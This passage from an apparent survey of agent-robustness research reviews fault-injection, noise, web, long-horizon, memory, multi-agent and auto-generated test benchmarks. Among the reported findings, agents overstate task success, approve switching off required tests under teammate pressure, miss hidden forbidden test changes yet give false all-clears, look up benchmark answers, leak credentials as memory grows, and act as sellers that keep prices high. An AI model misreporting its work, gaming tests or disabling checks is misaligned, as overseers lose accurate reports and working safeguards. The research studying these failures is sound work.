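The researchers think the model improved because randomized training made it more persistent. Of the 1,194 tests with a failed call, the public model failed 808, and in 380 of those it made no second call. The model with randomized training failed 702 and made no second call in about 240. Failures from wrong calls rose from 428 to about 460, as expected if the model simply tries again more often.

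This is evidence that practice with one kind of disturbance can change how an agent responds to another. Whether the change is an improvement depends on the tool. More than 40% of the gain came from rate limits and rejected credentials, the errors where an immediate retry is least likely to be right. Greater persistence could raise the refund agent's 5% rate of careless retries.

Training on the relevant disturbance helped more than training only on other kinds. In a separate experiment, training only on changes to the text and the set of tools raised accuracy under misleading tool information from 18.8% to 23.0%. Accuracy reached 30.3% when a training set of the same size also included misleading information. All these results come from one small model, and the researchers leave open whether the method works on larger ones.

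Generating the benchmark's perturbations cost less than $10, and testing the 20 smaller models took about 4.3 hours on a graphics processor. The single-turn format and fixed error messages keep the cost and running time low, but they also exclude the multi-step tasks in which a software agent can do the most damage.

### Faults during longer tasks

Gupta used tasks with several steps, such as finding and booking the cheapest flight, and checked the final state of a simulated database. The study measured reliability as a function R(*k*, ε, λ), the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at a task when the instructions are perturbed with intensity ε and the tools fail with intensity λ. This measure can show whether rewording and tool faults do more harm together than separately.

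In practice the grid was small, with 20 tasks, two attempts at each, three levels of rewording and two of faults. The models were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both old by late 2026. The success rate with Gemini fell from 96.9% with the original instructions to 88.1% with the heaviest rewording, and to 84% with both rewording and faults.

Gupta then injected one type of fault at a time and concluded that rate limits did the most harm. Agents succeeded in 93.75% of episodes with rate limits only and 96.25% with a mixture of faults. Each figure comes from 80 episodes, so the difference is only two episodes. The ranking agrees with *AgentRobustBench*, where rate limits also did more harm than timeouts, but Gupta's data alone are not enough to establish it.

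Gupta's harness, *AgentRobustBench* and *Bench2Robust* (2026) all return a timeout message without running the tool. *Bench2Robust* adds faults to existing benchmarks. Each call to an available tool has a 60% chance of returning a normal result, and the harness can also block a tool for the whole run, so that the agent has to find another way to finish. Together, these faults test whether an agent can tell a temporary fault from a permanent one. However, because the harness never runs the tool when it reports an explicit error, it can't test how an agent handles a payment that went through despite an error message.

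The harness would need only a small change to produce the double refund. It would run the refund, discard the confirmation and return the timeout message. *Bench2Robust* already does something similar for three silent faults, in which the tool runs and the harness alters only what the agent reads. The scoring program would also have to count payments. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, found that in many failures the agent gave a plausible reply but changed stored data incorrectly, and that results varied between attempts at the same task. It therefore recommends checking the final state and any side effects.

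### Noise modeled on real logs

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases its disturbances on problems that were both common and damaging in a large collection of logs of people using agents. It includes five kinds of user noise, such as contradictory instructions and changes of subject, and five kinds of tool noise, such as missing data and failed calls.

The researchers then made the noise adversarial. They had a language model generate the disturbances and repeatedly revised its instructions to lower the success of OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. They then kept the instructions fixed and used them to test 24 models, with four attempts at each task. Like the search for high regret, the method targets situations that are hard but possible.

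Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average, apparently a relative decline. For τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench customer-service test, the results work out to an average success rate of 64% without noise, 56% with user noise and 42% with tool noise. Tool noise lowered GPT-5.2's score from 81% to 61%, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning from 73% to 57%. Qwen3-Max with extended reasoning did best without noise, at 87%, but fell to 56% with tool noise, below both GPT-5.2 and Claude. Testing with noise might therefore change which model a developer chooses.

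Although the noise was designed against o3, it hurt o3 less than any other model in percentage points, lowering it from 70% to 57%. This shows that disturbances tuned on one model can carry over to others, which testers need in order to reuse the same test on the next release.

Wang and colleagues also varied when the noise occurred. For most models, noise did more harm in the middle of a task than at the beginning or end. They suggest that an agent is cautious at first, but by the middle has enough information to act confidently on a false signal. A harness that injects its error only at the first call, as *AgentRobustBench* does, would miss this effect. The result resembles those from the robot-hand experiments in which the physics changed partway through a run.

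Of the types of tool noise, failed calls lowered the average score the most, to 0.31. Some of these failures may resemble the double refund. Wang and colleagues describe a noise generator that rewrites what a tool has returned, so an action may already have taken effect when the agent reads that it failed. τ²-bench checks the state of a database, so it could detect some repeated actions, but the average scores do not separate these from other failures and cannot show how often agents acted twice.

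### Random failures with a known best plan

Most of these benchmarks compare an agent's score with and without faults, which does not show the best an agent could do when its tools are unreliable. *ResiliBench* (Ao, Min and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing this. It gives each simulated tool known failure probabilities and uses a Markov decision process to calculate the sequence of steps with the highest expected success. The benchmark has 5,040 tasks built from 30 tools, and it varies the quality of the agent's instructions as well as the tools' behavior.

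Agents succeeded in 62.1% of tasks when their instructions included the calculated plan, in 54.3% when the plan contained flaws, and in 50.8% when the instructions only asked them to reason step by step. Testers could use the calculated plan as the reference for measuring regret, to separate failures the agent could have avoided from bad luck with the tools. However, the plan is optimal only for the failure probabilities that the designers chose.

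### Changed rules on websites

Web agents act by clicking and typing in a browser. For *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten working websites with 149 tasks. They tested eight models on each task under normal conditions and under six perturbations, applied one at a time. An agent's score is the share of intermediate and final checkpoints it reached.

| Condition | Average share of checkpoints reached |
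|---|---|
| Normal site | 54% |
| Hidden or redundant page elements | 50% |
| Shifted, rotated or resized elements | 46% |
| Clicks and text entries that randomly fail | 46% |
| Pop-up windows | 43% |
| Double-clicks required, with a notice on the page | 31% |
| Double-clicks required, without a notice | 26% |

Changing the rule hurt performance far more than the random failures did, even though the failures affected 35% of actions. GPT-5.2 fell from 55.5% to 23.4% when it had to discover the double-click rule, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 55.0% to 28.9%. The older o4-mini had the best average across all conditions. This adds to the evidence that newer models are not necessarily more robust, though the models already differed on the normal sites.

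Graduate students in computer science completed every task under every condition, usually in seven to ten steps, which shows that the perturbed tasks were possible and that broken websites did not cause the agents' losses. The students' success is not evidence that the perturbations are common. The largest loss came from requiring a double-click to follow a link, one of the least realistic conditions, because few real websites work that way.

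The study also compared the tasks agents reported completing with the tasks they actually completed. Agents overstated their success even on normal sites. With the changed click rule, they reported up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved. A company that relied on agents' own reports in deployment would miss most of these failures, which are easy to detect in a test where a program checks the pages.

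### Many stressors at once

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) comes closest to domain randomization as roboticists practice it. Its agents play a text game on a grid, where they must collect three keys and leave through a door while seeing only the 25 squares around them. A program generates a new map for each game and draws three settings at random: up to 20% of the visible squares appear wrongly, up to 10% of moves fail, and up to 20% of squares have their contents hidden. The game also changes its rules every 25 steps, moves the player to another square every 50, and changes the player's abilities after 100.

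With everything active, the share of games won was:

| Model | 6 × 6 grid | 8 × 8 grid | 10 × 10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers emphasize that the models' ranking changes with grid size. But each percentage comes from only 50 games and has a standard error of up to 7 points, so chance could explain most of the changes in rank among the four stronger models. It could also explain why Gemini 3 Pro did better on the largest grid than on the middle one.

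Some losses may also be unavoidable. The standard map contains two keys, and the player needs three. The third has to come from a hidden square or from one of two special squares, each of which has at most a 50% chance of producing a key. If each special square works only once, both will fail in at least a quarter of games, and even a perfect player then depends on luck with the hidden squares. The generated video games had the same problem, since some of their levels were impossible.

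Running all the stressors together can reveal failures that need a combination, but it makes their causes hard to identify. The researchers therefore also tested single stressors, with five games per setting, which is enough to notice a large effect but not to rule out a small one.

### Coverage of combinations, repetitions and newer models

The designs differ in ways that affect which failures they can find.

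| Benchmark | Several conditions at once | Attempts per task and condition | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentRobustBench* | Only in one side experiment | 1 | o4-mini, Qwen3.5-9B |
| Gupta | Rewording and faults together | 2 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Wang and colleagues | Main results separate user and tool noise | 4 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Bai and colleagues | No | 1 | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 |
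| Pezeshkpour and Hruschka | All stressors together | 1 in each of 50 random games per grid size | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro |

The newest of these models were about a year old by December 2026, and none was among the strongest then available, so the exact losses are out of date. However, several of the studies found that models with better ordinary scores can lose more under stress, so a developer has reason to repeat the tests on a new model instead of assuming that it no longer has the problem.

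None of the designs repeats a situation often enough to find a rare error by the model itself. Even if every run lost its confirmation, four attempts would have only a 19% chance of catching the refund agent's 5% failure. These benchmarks are suited to finding situations in which agents fail often, so they detect context-dependent failures, such as a web agent never discovering the double-click rule, much better than occasional careless decisions.

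### From test scores to failure rates in use

None of these studies compares its failure rates with those of the same agents in real use. Wang and colleagues took their types of noise from real logs, which is evidence that the problems occur, but they tuned the noise to do as much harm as possible. Each perturbation in *AgentRobustBench* is supported by a bug report or study, but a single report can only show that a problem happened, not how often it happens.

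Designers mostly choose the fault frequencies themselves. Under Gupta's medium setting, 17.5% of tool calls go wrong, compared with 40% of calls to available tools in *Bench2Robust*. High rates help testers find failures, but testers have to correct for them before predicting what will happen in deployment.

Suppose an agent's success rate falls by 43 percentage points when a service returns a "too many requests" error. If this happens in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks, the error lowers the overall success rate by 0.043 points. At a company whose service is often overloaded, it might happen in 1 task in 10 and lower the rate by 4.3 points. Each company could adjust the benchmark result for how often the error appears in its own logs, if the benchmark reports results for each fault separately and the simulated fault has the same effect as the real one.

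Gupta nevertheless offers a general rule that an agent with 90% accuracy on a benchmark can be expected to reach 70% to 80% in production. The study has no production data to support this. The same agent could do better than 90% with a reliable service and well-trained users, or worse than 70% where calls fail in ways the benchmark didn't include.

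## Experiments on software agents: longer runs and more agents

Most benchmarks with injected faults give one agent a fairly short task. Other experiments look for scale-dependent failures more directly by lengthening the run, adding to the agent's stored history or workload, or having several agents work together.

### Reliability per step

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing *t* steps is then *p*ᵗ. An agent that is 99.9% reliable per step completes 100 steps about 90% of the time, but 1,000 steps only 37% of the time:

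0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90 and 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the length *H* at which the success rate falls to *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

For a success rate of 50%, *H* is 69 steps if the agent is 99% reliable per step and 693 steps if it is 99.9% reliable.

Testers need long runs because real agents depart from the formula. If it were exact, short runs would be enough to measure *p*, since a thousand steps contain one mistake on average whether they form one run or ten. But an agent that notices a mistake can often correct it, which makes long runs more reliable than the formula predicts. Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes, which makes long runs less reliable. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes web agents that keep using an outdated reference to part of a page until they run out of steps.

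*Beyond pass@1* (2026) found success rates both below and above the formula's predictions across 23,392 runs with ten models. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22% of tasks about four times as long, for which the formula predicts 33%. The average over all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the formula predicts about 34%. Longer tasks may also differ from short ones in ways other than length, so experiments that keep the task fixed are more informative.

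### Longer runs of the same task

Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each with a number. On every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right, but when they answered without reasoning first, even the best model with up to 32 billion parameters made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, so *p* was not constant.

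To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. They made more new errors as the share of errors in the history rose. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. GPT-5, also reasoning, could add more than 2,100 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, which by the formula corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. Agents that reason may therefore avoid this problem, although adding numbers leaves out most of what can go wrong in a real task.

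Long runs can also trigger software that short runs never use. When the record of a run becomes too long for the model to read, many agent systems replace it with a summary. In one set of training runs described in *T1* (2026), the requested summary was too long for the available space, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The agents kept only a fragment of their history and repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. A refund agent with this fault could refund a customer twice.

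Some benchmarks control length more precisely. *LOCA-bench* (2026) keeps the task the same and enlarges the environment, so the agent has more to read. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) has separate settings for the length of a task and the number of decoys, and 13 models did worse as either increased. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording when each run first fails, not just whether it succeeds. A tester could then see whether most failures come early, when short tests would catch them, or late.

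### Accumulated history

An agent that keeps a memory between tasks can carry months of history into a short task. Watching such an agent over time is not enough to show whether memory causes its failures. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on a mailbox from the energy company Enron, covering the period before its collapse. Safety violations, such as disclosing private information, accumulated both with and without memory because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

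The researchers therefore saved a copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and tried the same 40 requests on each copy. They counted a violation only if the same model handled the request safely without memory. In a simulated medical practice and a simulated university office, the violation rate rose to about 30–50% for memory systems that searched widely through old material, but stayed at roughly 10–20% for a system that used mainly recent material. Shuffling the history usually left the upward trend in place, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its order. The researchers had chosen requests that caused violations in a pilot, but randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates.

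They also tested agents that work on a developer's computer, with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated notes in memory. In all seven combinations of model and software, agents exposed passwords or other credentials more often as the notes grew longer. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) similarly found that agents in a simulated household acted unsafely more often when they retrieved seven or nine harmless past experiences than when they retrieved one or three.

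Writing an agent's history by hand is quicker than letting the agent build one, but it can hide failures caused by outdated experience. *Experience Rot* (2026) gave six models tasks for which their earlier experience was out of date. The models succeeded 46% of the time after doing the earlier task themselves, and 88% of the time when the researchers had written a history that included checking the stored result. The models copied this checking step. Outdated experience lowered success by 54 percentage points with the models' own histories and by 11 with the written ones.

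### An environment that keeps moving

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) keeps the clock running while the agent thinks, whereas most simulators pause. The benchmark has 1,120 scenarios on a simulated phone with 12 apps, where messages arrive and plans change while the agent works. One task is to ask colleagues who will order a cab, and to order it if nobody replies within three minutes. A program compares every change the agent makes, including its timing, with a reference solution.

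More reasoning helped GPT-5 with ordinary tasks but made it too slow for timed ones:

| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Success on tasks with many actions | Success on timed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

The researchers then repeated the timed tasks with the clock stopped while the model was generating text. GPT-5's success rate at high effort rose from 0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. These scores are from 2025 models, but the comparison shows how many failures a simulator can miss if it waits for the model. In the refund example, a colleague might refund an order while the agent is still thinking about it, which can't happen in a simulator that waits.

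A heavier workload can have a similar effect. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice problems nobody has assigned to them, such as a struggling colleague. Three leading models acted on such problems in 92% of runs on a quiet simulated workday, but in 72% on a busy day, when the problems were the same but the agents had more work of their own.

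### One agent compared with a team

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same software jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine, all running the same model. One team member managed the project and divided it among eight coders. The first job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000, but no program could do both.

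With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two other Claude models. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A team's result on one task is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on another.

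Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. On average, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams, but only 4 points higher after adjusting statistically for these three behaviors. This evidence is correlational, and the model reading the transcripts had access to the outcome of each run. For the recommender, the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap with only one of the five models.

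Changing the team's instructions gave more direct evidence. When one coder was responsible for the whole system's safety and the manager wrote a safety specification, teams did about as well as single agents on the sepsis task. The same changes worked for the recommender, except with Opus 4.6, where they closed only part of the gap. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help.

The experiment covers only Claude models, running either as a single agent or in a group of nine. The nine-agent setup also divides the work among the agents, so the experiment cannot show at what group size the problem begins.

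### One agent per user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people but share a resource. They compared one agent serving everyone with a team in which each user had their own agent. The 77 scenarios covered four settings. Claude Opus 5's results in three of them were:

| Shared resource | Measure | One agent for all | One agent per user |
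|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for running AI jobs | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging code | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

The single agent also saw every user's request, so it had more information as well as sole control. Across all the clinic scenarios, better instructions raised the teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

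In the fourth setting, agents placed a group order or booking, and one user had a special request. The single agent honored the request about twice as often as the teams did. In nearly all team runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before reading it. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases, 45.5% succeeded without any change, and 73.1% succeeded with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Unread messages could also lead two refund agents to pay the same refund.

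### Changing the size of the team

In the shared-budget setting, the proportion of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen for Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The scenarios also differed between team sizes, which may explain part of the fall.

Wu and colleagues kept the rules fixed and changed only the number of teammates and their work. In one task, the agent had to review code from each teammate, one of whom had deleted log entries that revealed a forbidden change to the tests. The researchers counted a false all-clear when the agent left some logs unopened, missed the deletion and still made a claim about every log. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 gave a false all-clear in none of 72 runs with four teammates, but in 53 of 72 with sixteen. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol opened every log in the largest teams.

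Further tests separated the effect of team size from the effect of workload. The two Claude models gave false all-clears in 27 of 56 runs with four teammates and sixteen pieces of code to review, but in none of 16 runs with sixteen teammates and four pieces of code. The workload caused the failure, so testers could find it without running sixteen agents.

The effect of pressure from teammates, by contrast, depended on their messages as well as their number. When one teammate asked Opus 5.5 to approve switching off a required test, the model agreed in 22% of runs. It agreed in 43% when 15 other teammates supported the request, and in 8% when 15 others were neutral.

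Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, show that even small groups of agents can have failures of interaction. In 4 of 15 runs, three simulated sellers that should have undercut one another kept prices high or raised them. The researchers varied the sellers' instructions but not their number, so the experiment cannot show whether larger groups are worse.

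### Adding scale to a randomized test

A randomizer that varies the wording, tools and faults but always gives the agent four pieces of code would probably never reveal the false all-clears, because it never generates a case with sixteen pieces, however many times the tester runs it. The same is true of a full memory, a failed summary or a message that arrives while the agent is thinking, if the randomizer never generates those conditions. Run length, stored history, workload, clock speed and the number of agents therefore belong among the settings to randomize.

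Testers can avoid repeating a long run for every test by starting short runs from a saved copy of it, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did with memory. A tester could save the refund agent's state after 200 refunds, then try many different requests from that point. *Experience Rot* suggests that the agent should process those 200 refunds itself.

### Predicting what happens at larger sizes

Wu and colleagues' results show how unreliable it can be to extend a trend:

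| Failure | 1 teammate | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 approves switching off a required test | 22% | 43% | 48% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash allows a forbidden medical procedure | 6% | 42% | 33% | 22% |
| Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 give a false all-clear | 0% | 0% | 21% | 74% |

A tester who stopped at four teammates would have expected the first two failures to keep rising and the third never to occur. Some of the differences may be due to chance, especially DeepSeek's decline after four teammates, which was measured with only 36 runs at each team size. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found a similar change in a test of cooperation, where GPT-5 mini's efficiency per agent fell from 95% with 10 agents to 30% with 20.

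*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a formula that predicts how many agents in a larger team contribute independent evidence. Its two parameters are estimated from a small pilot. The formula could help a developer decide whether more agents will improve an answer, but it does not predict new failures such as unread logs. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) finds little public evidence on how success in group cyberattack tests changes with the number of agents. It fits curves to results for three team sizes and warns against extending the curves to larger teams.

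Evidence is lacking partly because these experiments use so many tokens. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) ran groups of up to five agents for 200 rounds, but ran groups of ten for only 30 rounds, twice per model. Paliskara and colleagues used about 3.4 billion tokens to run 74 scenarios once each with teams of Opus 5 agents, or about 46 million per scenario. At that rate, the 60,000 ordinary runs needed to find the double refund would take about 2.8 trillion tokens.

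## Experiments on software agents: automatically generated tests, their defects and their cost

Most of the software tests described so far start from tasks that people wrote, which limits how many situations the tests can cover. AppWorld, a set of simulated apps with more than 450 callable functions, has only 750 tasks because its designers wrote them by hand.

A test needs an environment, an instruction and a checker, which is a program that determines whether the agent succeeded. A generator can use rules to assemble all three from parts whose behavior is known, or a language model can write them as new code.

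### Building the solution first

In *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents*, Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller (2025) describe RandomWorld, a generator built on 73 types of data, such as month names, movie titles and prices. Each type has one function that produces examples and another that recognizes them. Generation has five steps:

1. The program picks input and output types for a tool. A language model invents a name and description to match, then rates how realistic the tool is on a scale of 1 to 5. The program discards anything below 4.
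2. The program chains several tools together, choosing each so that the user's information or an earlier tool's output can serve as its input. It replaces any call that doesn't contribute to the last one.
3. It fills in the values. The last tool's output becomes the correct answer.
4. A language model writes the user's request without seeing the tools' outputs, so it can't give the answer away.
5. A language model attempts the task under easy conditions, with only the necessary tools, listed in the right order. The program discards the task if the model fails.

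About 11% of the tools and 60% of the environments survived. The researchers made 12,000 environments this way, mainly to train agents, and paid about $150 in model fees, or just over a cent per environment.

Working backwards from a solution guarantees that a correct answer exists, so a low score can't be due to an impossible task. The last step still introduces a bias. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that it can discard a task with clear instructions because it is too hard for the checking model, and those may be the tasks a tester most wants.

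RandomWorld's generated tools also have no lasting effects. They return random values of the right type and give the same output if the agent repeats a call. A refund tool of this kind would return a confirmation number without recording a payment. The checker would compare only the agent's final answer with the expected one, so an agent that sent the refund twice would pass.

Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Blind Following*, also begin with a solution, but then mislead the agent about it. Their benchmark, MIRAGE, generates maps to navigate, dishes to cook and dungeon games. For a dungeon game, the program chooses the final enemy and a weapon that can beat it, then spreads the weapon's materials over the levels. It writes a correct guide for the agent, then either damages the guide or changes the environment so that the guide no longer applies. For example, a guide written in summer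 may mention green fir trees now covered in snow. After changing an environment, the program checks that the goal is still reachable.

The results for GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, were:

| Guide | Navigation | Cooking | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 98% | 70% |
| Missing information | – | 96% | 48% |
| Vague | – | 94% | 52% |
| No longer matches the environment | 65% | 91% | 42% |
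| Contains false details | 72% | – | 12% |
| None | 30% | – | 16% |

In the game, a guide with false details was no better than no guide. In one cooking task, the agent found that the corn on the farm wasn't ripe and saw corn in the store, but refused to buy it because the guide's instructions were to go to the farm. A refund agent could make the same kind of mistake with a help page that describes last year's payment system.

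Warning the agent that its guide might be wrong raised success from 48% to 60% when stored ingredients disappeared, but lowered it from 65% to 58% when the guide was correct. A developer who adds such a warning therefore also needs to repeat the ordinary tests.

Fu and colleagues can make the tasks harder by enlarging the maps or adding levels, which should keep the generator useful for stronger models. But the generator can still produce only the kinds of change that its programmers listed.

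### Having a model write the environment

AutoEnv (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) builds an environment from only a theme. A language model expands the theme into a description of the goals, rules and rewards, then converts it into a structured file. Coding agents then write the environment's code, a level generator, and a validator that checks the levels and estimates the highest possible score. They run the code and repair it until it works or they reach a limit.

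Each environment must then pass three checks. First, a simple agent plays it briefly to see whether it crashes. Second, the level generator must produce valid levels. Third, two agents play it, one using GPT-4o mini and the other the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1. If the weaker model consistently scores higher, the program discards the environment, on the assumption that its rewards are close to random.

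Of 100 themes, 65 produced an environment that passed every check. The average cost per environment was $4.12. If that is the cost of each attempt, each usable environment cost about $6.30, roughly 500 times as much as one from RandomWorld. For the extra money, a tester gets new rules rather than new combinations of existing parts.

The filter that compares the two models removed 22 of the 87 environments that reached it. Some of these probably had random rewards. But the experiments with injected faults showed that models with better ordinary scores can lose more under stress, so the filter would also remove an environment that exposes a weakness specific to the stronger model.

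The estimate of the highest possible score is also approximate, and agents sometimes exceeded it. If a tester calculates regret from an estimate that is too low, the agent will look closer to perfect than it is.

Zhang and colleagues selected 36 of the environments as a benchmark, on which seven models earned 12% to 49% of the available reward. Performance fell by 68.8% when they reversed the meaning of the descriptions in some environments, for example by describing poison as healthy, without changing the rules. These environments are small games with about six possible actions on average, so the same failures may not occur in business software.

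### From one failure to a set of related tests

A single failed test leaves its cause uncertain. The agent may have a general weakness, or that one task may be unusually hard or broken. To tell these apart, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, use each failure to generate more tests. Their method has five steps:

1. **Build a variant.** ProbeAgent starts from a benchmark task that the agent has already failed once. A language model changes the setting or the practical demands but keeps the question and the required outcome.
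2. **Validate it.** A reference solution must pass, and doing nothing must fail. A second session of the same model then reads the instruction and the checker to look for shortcuts, missing rules and leaked solutions. It cannot edit the test. A rejected candidate goes back to the builder, for up to five rounds or 30 minutes.
3. **Run the agent.** It usually gets three attempts at each environment.
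4. **Explain each failure.** A model reads the record of the run and states what the agent did wrong, when, under what condition, and what it should have done.
5. **Build sibling tasks.** ProbeAgent aims for three new tasks that keep the suspected condition and change the rest, such as the subject, the data or the file format. A model then judges whether the agent makes the same mistake.

Suppose an agent adds up the figures in a spreadsheet but stops before saving the report. A sibling task might require it to query a database and save the result in another format. If the agent again calculates the result but doesn't save it, that supports the explanation that it tends to stop before saving. If it saves a file with the wrong result, it has failed in a different way.

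The researchers tested 22 configurations, each a language model combined with the software that runs it as an agent. They built 347 environments from 14 starting tasks and collected 1,244 failures. Recurring mistakes included handing a customer over to a human colleague and then omitting the required closing steps, and continuing to plan a tool call without ever making it.

Of 239 proposed explanations, 119 reached sibling testing before the budget ran out:

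| Result in the sibling tasks | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Same mistake in at least two-thirds of them | 20 |
| Same mistake in some, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
| Same mistake in none | 48 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

About half of the 94 explanations with enough siblings never recurred. A developer who read only the original failures might have spent time fixing problems specific to one task.

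When an agent makes a mistake only occasionally, the mistake's failure to recur is weak evidence that it is task-specific. Suppose all three siblings lose the confirmation of a refund in every run, and the agent attempts each sibling three times. If the agent pays twice in 5% of runs, there is a 63% chance that no double payment occurs in the nine runs, and ProbeAgent would then label a real weakness "task-specific". The chance of the mistake appearing in two or more siblings is only about 6%.

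The choice of starting tasks is a bigger obstacle to finding deployment-only failures. ProbeAgent must start from a task that the agent fails, but a developer looking for these failures usually has an agent that passes. Of 12 tasks considered from two programming benchmarks, the agent solved six and the researchers could not build the other six, so none was usable. A tester could drop this requirement and generate variants of tasks that the agent passes, but many more runs would then end without a failure.

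The starting tasks also limit variety. The researchers sorted the failures into groups, and in a breakdown covering 16 of the configurations, five of the 14 tasks accounted for about 94% of those groups.

### Defects in generated tests

Huang and colleagues recorded how many tests their validation rejected, which shows how often a capable model writes a bad test. In 1,451 rounds of building, 349 candidate tests failed the execution checks. The reviewer rejected another 638, or 58% of those that had passed. Only about a third of the rounds produced an acceptable test.

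The reviewer could report several problems in one round. Six of its eight kinds of finding have a fairly clear effect on test results:

| Defect | Rounds | Usual effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut earns the reward without the intended work | 565 | Hides failures |
| The checker does not evaluate the requested outcome | 323 | Hides failures |
| The checker enforces a requirement that the instruction does not mention | 255 | Creates false failures |
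| The instruction leaves out a rule the agent needs | 220 | Creates false failures |
| Nobody could follow the instruction as written | 92 | Creates false failures |
| The environment reveals the solution | 51 | Hides failures |

The execution checks miss shortcuts because neither the reference solution nor an agent that does nothing takes one. A refund test that verifies only that the customer received the money would miss the double payment but still pass both checks, because the reference solution, which pays once, passes the test and the agent that does nothing fails it.

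A third execution check would catch this. Besides the correct solution and the empty one, the tester could write a solution with a known mistake, such as sending the refund twice, and require the checker to reject it. This works only for mistakes the tester has thought of, but one such solution can screen thousands of generated refund tests.

False failures are easier to notice than false passes, but they take more work to deal with. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 generated tests once each, the checker wrongly rejects correct work in 3% of them, and the agent really fails in 1%. About 30 of the 40 reported failures will be false. That share increases as real failures become rarer.

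A manual audit of 20 randomly chosen environments that had passed ProbeAgent's validation found defects in six. One had a wrong expected answer, and the other five had unclear output formats. Some checkers, for instance, required exact spacing that the instruction never specified. Because the sample was small, the true share of flawed environments could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

Other checks were more favorable. The reference solution worked in all nine audited environments where every agent had failed. An automatic classification attributed 95% of 940 failures to the task itself, 3.1% to the software around the agent and 1.9% to formatting. This is compatible with the audit, because a test with an unclear format can also catch real mistakes. However, the classification relied on a model's judgment rather than on human review, as the audit did.

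Tests written by people have defects too. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench. ProbeAgent's execution check would have rejected those tasks.

Reading the agents' logs exposes further problems. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) evaluated nine models on nine benchmarks and used a language model to inspect logs from four of them. Some agents searched the internet for the benchmark's answers instead of solving the task. Others used the wrong credit card to book flights, which would be a serious failure in deployment. The researchers also had to drop one agent's results, after paying for the runs, because its example data contained leaked test material.

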